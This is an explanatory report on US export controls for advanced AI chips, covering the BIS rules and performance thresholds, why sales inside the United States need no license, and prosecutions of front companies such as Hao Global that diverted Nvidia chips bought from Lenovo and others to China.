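# How AI chips sold in the United States reach China, and how promotion there affects export controls

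## What the US chip controls cover and why a sale inside the United States needs no license

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, introduced the present controls in October 2022. It enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with civilian and military uses. A company needs a BIS license to ship a controlled chip to China, but generally doesn't need one to sell the same chip to a buyer in Texas. Since the controls began, US prosecutors have charged a number of people with sending chips bought inside the United States on to China.

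Leakage occurs when a controlled chip lawfully sold for use elsewhere ends up in China. It usually happens through diversion, which means sending goods to a place or user other than the one declared. Indirect diffusion is a broader term that covers every route by which chips, or the computing power they provide, reach Chinese users through another buyer. US chip companies also continue to do business in China through permitted sales, events, partner programs, developer software and technical support. Whether this promotion makes indirect diffusion harder to control is an open question, and any answer has to start with what the law requires of a seller.

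### AI chips, AI servers and the case for restricting them

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running a neural network both consist mostly of this arithmetic, so an AI chip does them much faster than a general-purpose processor. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed to draw images on screens. The best known come from Nvidia, a California company that designs its chips and has them made in Taiwan. Its H100 went on sale in 2022. The H20 is a related but much slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

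Buyers usually order AI servers rather than loose chips. An AI server is a computer that typically holds eight GPUs joined by very fast links, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking. One server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a large data center holds thousands of them. A computer that contains a controlled chip needs a license wherever the chip itself would.

When BIS (2023) revised the controls a year after introducing them, it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. It said the Chinese government wants to use such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to undercut US technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. But in a comment on the first rule,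 a member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and would keep the controls as focused as it could.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The 2022 rule covered a data center chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of its leading products but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and legally sold them in China.

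The 2023 rule, in force from November 17 of that year, closed that route. BIS dropped the test of link speed and measured computing power alone, in total and per unit of chip area. It also extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to many countries that are under a US arms embargo or that raise national security or missile concerns, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Applications for most of the added countries start from a presumption of approval, while those for China and other embargoed countries started from a presumption of denial. A headquarters rule also requires a license to send controlled chips anywhere outside the United States to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS reaffirmed that rule in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

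In January 2025, BIS issued a much broader framework, the AI Diffusion rule, and announced the rule's withdrawal that May, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's February 2026 overview, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.

### How BIS measures a chip

The yardstick of the 2023 rule is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

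TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Data sheets by convention count it as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula, and 2 × MacTOPS is therefore simply the operations per second that a manufacturer advertises. The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Multiplying by it stops a chip from looking stronger merely because it works with shorter and cruder numbers.

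The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Using 8-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip performs twice as many of them per second. If the two results differ for a chip, the higher one counts. Marketing material often lists a speed twice as high, which assumes that half the values in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. The rule uses the speed without that assumption.

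According to published specifications, the H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 2,370, between a sixth and a seventh of the H100's.

TPP alone would leave an opening for small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters (counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs). Both the H100 and the H20 measure about 814 square millimeters. A data center chip needs a license if it meets any one of four tests:

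| Test in the 2023 rule | H100 (TPP about 15,800, density about 19) | H20 (TPP about 2,370, density about 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Meets it, by more than three times | Does not |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Meets it | Does not |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Above the range | Misses by about 30 points of TPP |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Above the range | Misses on density |

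Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the last two limits, and for a time could sell it in China without a license. TPP does not measure memory, where the H20 is strong, and memory speed matters a good deal when a trained model answers users' questions. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China.

The controls do not cover most ordinary gaming cards. A chip that was neither designed nor marketed for data centers falls under the entry only if its TPP is at least 4,800, and even then a license exception may be available.

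### The acts that need a license

A chip that exceeds the thresholds is a controlled item, but it is legal to own or sell one. BIS licenses three kinds of movement of these chips.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines the first, export, as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner." Goods that only pass through other countries count as exports to their final destination, so a server that travels from Los Angeles to Shanghai through Malaysia is an export to China. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, defines reexport as the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item "within the same foreign country."

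If a server maker in California sells ten H100 servers to a company in Florida and delivers them there, the sale falls outside all three definitions. It is not an export, because the servers stay in the United States, or a reexport, because they do not move between two foreign countries. The servers do have a new owner and perhaps a new use, but an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. The same is true if the Florida company then sells the servers to a firm in Georgia.

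The principle extends even to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies and people who need a license even for goods that others may buy freely. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) states that the agency does not prohibit a US firm from selling goods to an employee or representative of a listed entity while that person is in the United States. The license requirement begins when the goods leave the country. BIS recommends "a high level of due diligence" but does not require it. The same document describes the agency's jurisdiction as limited to export, reexport and in-country transfer. The gap for domestic sales therefore comes from the basic design of a law about goods crossing borders. The headquarters rule does not close this gap, because it applies to destinations outside the United States.

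Remote access is a separate matter because a person who rents time on a chip in a distant data center receives no shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, to bring such access expressly under export control law.

### When a domestic sale does break the law

The most important exception depends on what the seller knows. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations, prohibits anyone, exporter or not, from selling, transferring, financing, storing, transporting or otherwise servicing an item subject to the regulations "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with the item. The same rule appears in BIS's list of general prohibitions as General Prohibition Ten. If the California server maker knows that the Florida company means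 to ship the machines to China without a license, the sale itself is a violation, even though both companies and the machines are in the United States at the time.

A domestic seller can also be liable for several related offenses. The same part of the regulations forbids helping or inducing someone else to commit a violation, conspiring to commit one, and entering into a transaction with intent to evade the rules. It also forbids making false statements or concealing material facts in connection with an export. BIS can also issue an order denying a named person export privileges, which may restrict that person's access to controlled items.

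Another exception is that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country and may need a license. This rule does not cover handing over finished chips.

BIS can impose fines and denial orders in administrative proceedings, but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. A conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

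### What counts as knowledge

A seller can be liable under the EAR without being certain of an illegal export. The regulations' definition of knowledge, which NYU's compliance and enforcement site quotes, dates from 1996 and includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts. The main US law against bribing foreign officials has had the same language since 1988, and prosecutors use it against companies that pay bribes through agents and then claim they didn't know.

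BIS has recently begun to use the full definition of knowledge, which includes "reason to know." *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) cites a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with a US exporter of chip-design software over exports to China. The company pleaded guilty in the criminal case, and its parallel settlement with BIS was based on both what it actually knew and what it had reason to know. The same definition applies to a reseller who never shipped anything abroad, but the case is only indirect evidence of how BIS would treat one, because it involved exports.

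In practice the standard depends on red flags, which BIS sets out in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. If nothing in the information that reaches a firm looks abnormal, the firm may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to "go behind" it. Once a red flag appears, the firm must inquire about the end use, the end user and the final destination country, and weigh what it learns. The sale may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise the firm should refrain or submit the facts to BIS. A firm that proceeds anyway risks officials later treating it as having known.

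In its guidance, BIS warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding information that might trigger this duty. A company may not, for example, have its sales staff tell customers to avoid discussing where the product is going. Doing so does not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. Management also cannot use its own ignorance as a defense, because what one employee knows may count as the company's knowledge.

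Many of the listed red flags fit sales of AI servers, though most of the flags are decades old. One is a product that does not match the buyer's line of business, such as BIS's example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others are a customer who has little or no business background, a customer who turns down routine installation and maintenance, and a freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipping for others) named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added guidance on the diversion of AI chips. Based on that guidance, Morrison Foerster advises checking whether a buyer has the electric power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered.

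BIS addresses most of this guidance to exporters and states that it neither changes nor interprets the EAR, so it is somewhat unclear how the guidance applies to a purely domestic seller. Such a seller should probably still take the flags seriously, because the ban on knowing sales applies to everyone and a jury could treat ignoring a warning sign as conscious disregard. The flags also include a buyer who is evasive about whether a product is "for domestic use, export or reexport," a question that makes most sense when the sale might be domestic. The standard does little to stop a buyer who takes care to look ordinary, because an honest seller who sees nothing odd has no duty to ask questions and commits no violation if the chips later reach China.

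### Who has to ask where the chips are going

A chip may change hands several times before anyone uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which installs the chips in its own machines. Still others buy through distributors, which are large wholesalers that sell mainly to resellers and rarely to end customers. Only a few distributors matter, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. There are many resellers, most of them small, and they are spread across the world.

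If every link in that chain lies inside the United States, none of the sellers has a standing legal duty to find out where the goods will end up. Many companies do run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who a buyer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for, but the EAR require them to ask only when something looks wrong. Nvidia, at the top of the chain, knows the least about the actual buyer, since its own customer is a server maker that is well known and has good reason to buy thousands of chips. The reseller at the bottom meets the actual buyer and is best placed to notice a red flag, but it is often a small firm with few compliance staff and a large commission at stake.

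One red flag in the BIS guidance comes close to a general duty to look beyond the immediate buyer. It applies when the ultimate owner or user of an order is uncertain, as when a distributor with no manufacturing business orders factory equipment. BIS lists advanced computing items among the goods whose ultimate owner or user a supplier would typically know. Taken literally, this might cover many ordinary sales of AI servers through distributors. But the guidance refers to exporters, reexporters and transferors, and a company selling from one US warehouse to another does not fall into any of these categories.

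Exporting a controlled server, unlike selling it inside the United States, may require a license. The exporter must determine whether the destination and recipient require one and, if so, apply with documents about the transaction. Before the goods leave, the exporter or its freight forwarder must also file the shipment details electronically in a system open to BIS and customs officers. Since 2023 the exporter has also had to put the control classification of an advanced chip or server on the commercial invoice, so that companies abroad can tell what they are receiving. If a server has passed through three American owners, the export filing may be the first time anyone has to declare its destination to the government. The exporter makes that declaration, and an exporter engaged in diversion has a strong incentive to lie.

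According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them. Foreign resellers are still bound by the EAR, which applies to the goods wherever they go, but enforcing it against them is harder. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but a criminal case requires an indictment and extradition, and tracing a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical without help from that company's government. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through its paperwork is not feasible. They think such checks are most useful for confirming that US companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers, though forged documents can defeat the checks even then.

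### Why billing figures do not locate chips

In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 percent. On total revenue of about $130 billion, Nvidia invoiced more than $23 billion to Singapore and delivered less than $3 billion in goods there.

The difference does not establish that chips were diverted, because a billing address shows only which office receives the invoice. Multinational companies often run their purchasing through a single office, and Nvidia says its customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing while the products almost always go elsewhere. A company with a finance office in Singapore and data centers in Ohio would produce this pattern without breaking any rule, but a company that planned to send the machines to China would produce it too.

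Shipping figures come only slightly closer to showing where the chips are. They record where Nvidia sent its products, which is often a factory where another company builds them into servers. The finished servers are then shipped elsewhere, and Nvidia's accounts don't record where. Government records are limited too. Avellar and Grunewald point out that license applications and export filings show how much has gone to a place over time, not how much is there now. A domestic sale may not involve an export filing at all.

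## Hao Global: a domestic sale by Lenovo that ended in China

In October 2024 Hao Global, a small company in Sugar Land, Texas, ordered 60 boards of Nvidia H100 chips from Lenovo, a computer maker headquartered in Beijing and Morrisville, North Carolina. The following month a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina and sent them by air to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Lenovo did not need a license to sell the chips to an American company, but Hao Global sent them to Hong Kong without the license that export required.

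Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty to smuggling in an investigation that the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called theirs the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The authorities have not accused Lenovo of anything.

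### The orders and the money

Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014, but the company was inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It then agreed to buy 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) gives the total price as $160,815,000. Hao Global was a front company, a firm that poses as the real buyer to hide who will receive the goods.

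In March 2026, The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business, published the fullest account of Hsu's plea agreement. Two Chinese companies, unnamed in the agreement, paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. On the first order, worth $10.8 million, Hsu told Lenovo's US compliance team that the chips were for an end user in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The chips came on baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs. Hsu traveled to North Carolina on November 12 to inspect them, Covering Katy News reported, and then described them in the shipping papers as "Computer Servers." They left for Singapore on November 25.

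The customer for the second order was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards. This time he told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen firm, Shengda Global Service Technology, controls Fortune Global. Someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to the publication's questions.

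BIS agents stopped the first installment of the second order, 32 baseboards, in Atlanta on February 24, 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* cites "incorrect and misclassified shipping information" on the shipment. Hsu carried on after the detention, and eighteen days later, on March 14, Hao Global scheduled another pickup at the distribution center. The chips reached a logistics company's warehouse in New York the next day.

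The account of that pickup comes from O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the sworn statement of a BIS special agent in the case against Gong. O'Neill does not name "Houston Company-1" or the "U.S. Global Technology Company", but the details match Hao Global and Lenovo.

### What Hsu admitted

On October 10, 2025, Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court kept the records sealed until December 8. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and his associates exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of controlled chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

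The pleas establish that Hsu knowingly broke the law, but it is less clear how many of the surrounding details he admitted. The Justice Department's release states as fact that he falsified shipping papers and that he and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers originating in China. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas was more careful, attributing both points to the charges in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The plea agreement describes payments from two Chinese companies, so the exact sum is probably the only part of the funding still in doubt.

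Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which may shorten his sentence. His plea does not prove anything against Gong or Yuan.

### The relabeling and the allegations against Gong

Gong, a Chinese citizen, owns a small technology company in Brooklyn. Prosecutors allege that he hired and directed workers who covered the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels for "SANDKYAN," a brand that agents believe does not exist.

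O'Neill relies heavily on one of these workers and on the messages on his phone. The worker told agents he had relabeled boxes for Gong four or five times in New Jersey warehouses. He received the addresses through a group chat whose title translates as "stick labels in warehouses." On April 29, 2025, Gong allegedly posted an address there and announced 60 units, and that evening a member of the group reported finishing all 60. The worker also said Gong never explained the purpose of the work, though the worker suspected "it was not a good thing." A jury would have to decide whether Gong knew the goods were going to China illegally.

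The false labels matched false export filings. From March 12 to May 13, 2025, a New York shipping company declared a series of exports to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as various adapters that needed no license. The listed exporter's Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. A bill of lading from mid-March named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of 23 "Sandkyan" adapters. Agents had not opened that shipment, but O'Neill believes the adapters were Nvidia GPUs because the false description matched others in the case.

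The strength of the link between Gong's alleged work and Hsu's purchases must also be inferred. The chips that Hao Global picked up in March went to the logistics company that later stored the relabeled goods in New Jersey. The company's representative told agents that workers came to "test" every shipment it handled for one Chinese client, and that all of the client's shipments then went to the same New York shipping company. This is good circumstantial evidence that workers relabeled Hao Global's March chips. The evidence linking Hsu's purchases to the pallets that agents found in May is weaker, because the few documents with them pointed to a retailer in Massachusetts and a purchaser in Australia. Neither complaint accuses the retailer of a crime. Covering Katy News described the cases against Gong and Yuan as separate schemes, while the Department of Justice describes the two men as charged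 "in relation to" Hsu's.

### How agents found the warehouse, and the allegations against Yuan

BIS first intercepted Hsu's chips in Atlanta, about four months after his first purchase. It reached the relabeling operation another two and a half months later. On May 10, 2025, agents learned that a warehouse in New Jersey held pallets of Nvidia GPUs bound for China. In an interview that day, the logistics company's representative told them that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. O'Neill does not identify who first alerted the agents. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of verification methods discussed in the previous section, told The Wire China that somebody had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart."

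An undercover agent visited on May 12 and watched two workers change the labels. One told him in Mandarin that they were doing it for "export purposes." Agents removed the goods the next day.

The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it. According to Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the BIS affidavit against Yuan, a man connected with the Hong Kong logistics company contacted the agent and offered $1 million for the chips' return, on condition that somebody inspect them first. The government went along with the offer. Six inspectors arrived on May 27 and checked the boxes against an inventory, and the $1 million arrived in a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came for the goods the next morning, BIS formally detained everything.

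Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, a Virginia data center company with a parent in Beijing. Fox alleges that he joined the conspiracy around May 21, after agents had already taken the chips. At least four of the six inspectors worked for his company. When a contact asked him to make sure the inspectors did not reveal where the goods were going or mention China, he replied, "Alright." Fox also alleges that Yuan took part in discussions about presenting his company to BIS as the real customer. One planning document listed the weak points of that story, including that close scrutiny would expose a Colorado company in the chain as a shell.

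Some of the messages could help Yuan. He asked what the Hong Kong company had to do with the goods and wanted a response to investigators "based on the facts." He later warned that altered documents would be easy to spot, which could reflect either worry about getting caught or reluctance to lie.

Fox also alleges that an employee removed the Nvidia labels from 85 older A100 chips, worth about $663,000, that were in Asiacom's Virginia office in May 2025. The employee, who was cooperating with the government, acted on instructions from a man linked to the Shenzhen firm and then gave the labels to agents. Yuan allegedly objected to replacing them with fake labels. The paperwork first listed the destination as Germany and then as Taiwan, and BIS detained the chips in June.

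### Where the criminal cases stand

| Defendant | Charge | Plea | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Guilty | 10 years in prison for smuggling, 5 for the export charge |
| Hao Global | The same | Guilty | Fine of twice the gross gain, and probation |
| Fanyue Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | Not guilty | 10 years in prison |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiracy to violate export control law | Not guilty | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

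The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas still listed that date in late January. The Wire China's account, published after that date, reports no sentence. Gong and Yuan were then awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Neither that account nor the prosecutors' releases give a trial date or report a forfeiture order, and the outcome of all three cases after March 2026 is uncertain. The chips and money that agents seized become the government's property only if a court orders it.

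### The price per chip and the number delivered

Hao Global agreed to buy 7,032 chips, so the average price was

$160,815,000 ÷ 7,032 ≈ $22,900.

The two orders with published details are consistent with this. The first was $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, which is $180,000 a board, or $22,500 a chip if each board carried eight. The second was $55.6 million for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, an average of about $23,200 a chip. If the H100s cost the same as before, Hsu was paying about $23,500 for each H200, only 4 percent more than for an H100. These prices cover the baseboards but not the rest of a server.

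Most of the 7,032 chips never reached Hao Global. The company paid $53 million of the $160.8 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. At $22,900 each, that is roughly 2,200 chips, a little under a third of the order. The two complaints give a higher figure for purchases, at least $60 million, which would be about 2,600 chips. The Atlanta shipment explains part of the difference, because 32 full baseboards hold 256 chips worth about $6 million. No published document gives a count of the chips delivered.

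The widely reported figure of $160 million therefore describes what Hsu agreed to buy. CyberScoop overstated the sales when it reported that his company sold that amount to Chinese businesses. Several sums in this case are also close to $50 million and easy to confuse, including the money wired from China, the estimated value of the chips that got through, and the more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash that the Justice Department says it seized. The goods from New Jersey (about $30.3 million), the Atlanta boards, the 85 chips from Virginia and the $1 million payment add up to about $38 million, and the department's release does not itemize the rest.

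### What Lenovo could have known

Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that, according to court documents, had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The company also says it runs a rigorous compliance program and has fully cooperated with the authorities. Lenovo is partly headquartered in China, but that made no legal difference to a sale inside the United States.

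The description fits the first order better than the second. In October, Hsu claimed to have an American end user. In early 2025 he named a Thai one, so Lenovo had been told that the chips it was selling to an American company would leave the country. Delivery still took place in North Carolina, and exports to an ordinary customer in Thailand needed no license, as Fox notes. But a seller who hears that goods are going abroad has more reason to ask who will receive them.

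Lenovo would have broken the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the chips were headed for an illegal export. The smuggling statute is narrower and covers people who sell goods before export only if they do so "knowing the same to be intended for exportation contrary to any law." Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and Hsu would hardly have needed to lie to its compliance staff if the company had wanted to help him.

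"Reason to know" is a closer question, because some facts about Hao Global would have looked odd to anyone who checked. The company had done nothing for ten years, and the business address it gave was a vacant office suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes Ganjei, who called it a shell with "virtually no assets or resources." A customer with little or no business background is one of BIS's long-standing red flags, and this one wanted more than 7,000 of the most sought-after chips in the world. The amount may have stood out less inside Lenovo, because all of Hsu's planned purchases came to less than 1 percent of the $17.7 billion in revenue that Lenovo's infrastructure business had in 2025.

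The source of the money was harder for Lenovo to see. Fortune Global paid Hao Global, and Hao Global paid Lenovo, so the deposit in January would have looked like an ordinary payment from an American customer. Hsu's bank could see the wires from Asia, but Lenovo could have discovered them only by asking how a company with no assets and no recent business planned to pay for $55.6 million of equipment.

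Lenovo asked about the end user, and Hsu lied. He also acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without the proper licenses, and he and others allegedly produced false certificates stating that the chips would stay in the United States. Whether Lenovo met the knowledge standard depends largely on how carefully it weighed what he told it. Lenovo's compliance file is not public, and it is not known whether anyone at the company looked up Hao Global's history, visited its office or called the supposed customer in Thailand. Without that information, there is no good basis for concluding that Lenovo met the standard, though it is reasonable to ask whether it did.

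If Lenovo knew by the March pickup that BIS had detained the previous shipment, handing over more chips would be hard to explain, unless the company was already working with investigators. Neither Lenovo nor the government has disclosed when the company learned of the detention or when it began cooperating.

Grunewald thinks the server maker is more responsible for checking than Nvidia is. He told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and not be to blame if a company further down the chain failed to do its own. Nvidia responded that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help it ensure that sales comply with the export rules. In a sale like this one, Nvidia therefore relied on Lenovo's checks, and Lenovo relied at least partly on Hsu's word.

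Within a week, Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advised companies to identify the end user of AI chips even when the buyer is American, and to consider asking for end-use certificates. Identifying the end user is sound advice, but certificates would have done little here, since Hsu was willing to sign false ones. Their main value is probably that a buyer who signs one can't later claim ignorance. Evidence that doesn't come from the buyer is more useful, and some of it is easy to get. BIS agents only had to visit the Colorado exporter's address to find that nobody there knew the company. BIS didn't issue specific guidance on diverted AI chips until May 2025, when Hsu's purchases were nearly over.

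### The announcement about the H200

The Justice Department announced the case on December 8, 2025. On the same day, President Trump said he had told Chinese President Xi Jinping that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China, under conditions still to be settled. About 45 percent of the chips in Hsu's agreement were H200s.

The two announcements were hard to reconcile. Ganjei told reporters that the country that controlled these chips would dominate AI and so lead the future. Eight Democratic senators used a similar argument to criticize the president, CyberScoop reported. They called the H200 "vastly more capable than anything China can make" and warned that selling it would squander America's main advantage. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional." The Houston prosecutors' release, last updated on January 28, 2026,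 still describes exports of both chips to China as "strictly prohibited," although BIS had begun that month to review applications for some chips case by case.

Defense lawyers have made little public use of the reversal. Hsu's declined to comment, and those for Gong and Yuan did not respond to The Wire China. The reversal would be a weak defense against a guilty verdict, because the president proposed to allow sales under government conditions, while Hsu exported without a license and lied about the destination. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department must still prosecute violations of the law as it stood at the time. She added that even supporters of legal sales should want smugglers prosecuted, because black-market chips end up with unknown users and nobody is accountable for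 them. The reversal might help more at sentencing, where a lawyer could argue that the government no longer considers the H200 too dangerous to sell to China. That argument would be harder to make for the H100s, which Trump's announcement did not mention and which made up all of Hsu's first shipment.

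## Front companies and small server dealers in Florida and California

Since August 2025, prosecutors have brought at least four more cases against small buyers accused of obtaining or trying to obtain controlled chips for customers in China. Two of the buyers, ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer, were near Los Angeles. A third, Janford Realtor in Tampa, Florida, had the name of a real estate business. In the fourth case, three men allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers from a California manufacturer, but never received any.

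Nearly everything known about these four cases is an allegation, unlike the main facts about Hao Global, which Hsu's guilty plea settled. The Janford and Earthmade cases rest on indictments, which a grand jury approves if it finds probable cause. The other two began with criminal complaints, which rest on an agent's sworn statement.

| | Janford Realtor | ALX Solutions | Earthmade Computer | Zheng, Kelly and English |
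|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A front company in Tampa | A company in El Monte, California | A server dealer in City of Industry, California | Two Thai companies, in name only |
| Seller | An electronics company in Alabama | Not named | US manufacturers, not named | Super Micro |
| Declared destination | Not published; the route ran through Malaysia and Thailand | Singapore and Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore | Thailand |
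| Value | More than $3.89 million in wires from China | Tens of millions of dollars | More than $300 million | About $170 million for the main order |
| First shipment to charge | About 13 months (October 2024 to November 2025) | Up to 34 months (October 2022 to August 2025) | Roughly three years (2023 to September 2026) | Nothing shipped; 29 months from order to charge |
| Latest official status | Four arrests, November 2025 | Two arrests, August 2025 | Owner arrested, October 2026 | Three people charged, March 2026 |

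Some of these statuses may be out of date. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (December 1, 2026) mentioned guilty pleas and judgments across five prosecutions, including Janford's, but it described only one plea, in the Super Micro case.

### Janford Realtor and its supplier in Alabama

Despite its name, Janford never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology to China* (2025). Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen in Tampa, and Cham Li, a Chinese citizen in California, owned the company. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that Ho, Li and Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, looked for customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another American company.

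The indictment describes four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and its TPP of about 5,000 is just over the 4,800 limit. Law enforcement stopped the other two exports. One consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and the other consisted of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

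The defendants received $3.89 million from China, according to the Justice Department. Tom's Hardware reported that figure as the total value of the deals, but the goods were probably worth more. The A100s that agents detained in the case against Yuan were worth about $7,800 each. At that price, Janford's 400 would be worth $3.1 million. The other 50 chips would add $1.2 million at the price Hsu was paying for H200s, not counting the supercomputers.

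Janford's supplier was an Alabama company run by Brian Raymond. Tom's Hardware identified it as Bitworks, a distributor of Nvidia and AMD products, and reported that it had acquired the hardware legally. Its sales to Janford were domestic, like Lenovo's to Hao Global. But prosecutors allege that Raymond supplied the GPUs as part of the conspiracy to export them, and have charged him with two counts of conspiracy, two of violating export control law, one of smuggling and seven of money laundering.

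If prosecutors prove those charges, the case will show how the ban on knowing sales applies to a seller who never ships anything abroad. The Justice Department's announcement gives no detail about what Raymond knew or how he learned it, so the strength of the case against him is hard to judge. Tom's Hardware called him the leader of the operation, but the charges point more toward Ho, who faces the most counts, with four for export violations and nine for money laundering.

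FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, cites Janford as an example of a loophole that lets Chinese firms operating in the United States buy advanced chips freely. It recommends that Congress limit Chinese firms' access to the chips wherever the firms are, and pass stronger due diligence laws. The limit on Chinese firms might have missed Janford, a Florida company with an American co-owner. A duty to check buyers fits the case better, though it would still have depended on an honest seller. A real estate firm ordering AI chips is about as odd as a bakery ordering lasers, which is BIS's example of a suspicious order.

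### Why shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked lawful

Until November 2026, an exporter could generally send an H100 server to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, because neither country was in the groups to which BIS had extended the license requirement in 2023. An exporter could describe the server accurately, name a company in Kuala Lumpur as the recipient and declare that the shipment needed no license. These statements would all be true if the server stayed there and the company had no Chinese parent.

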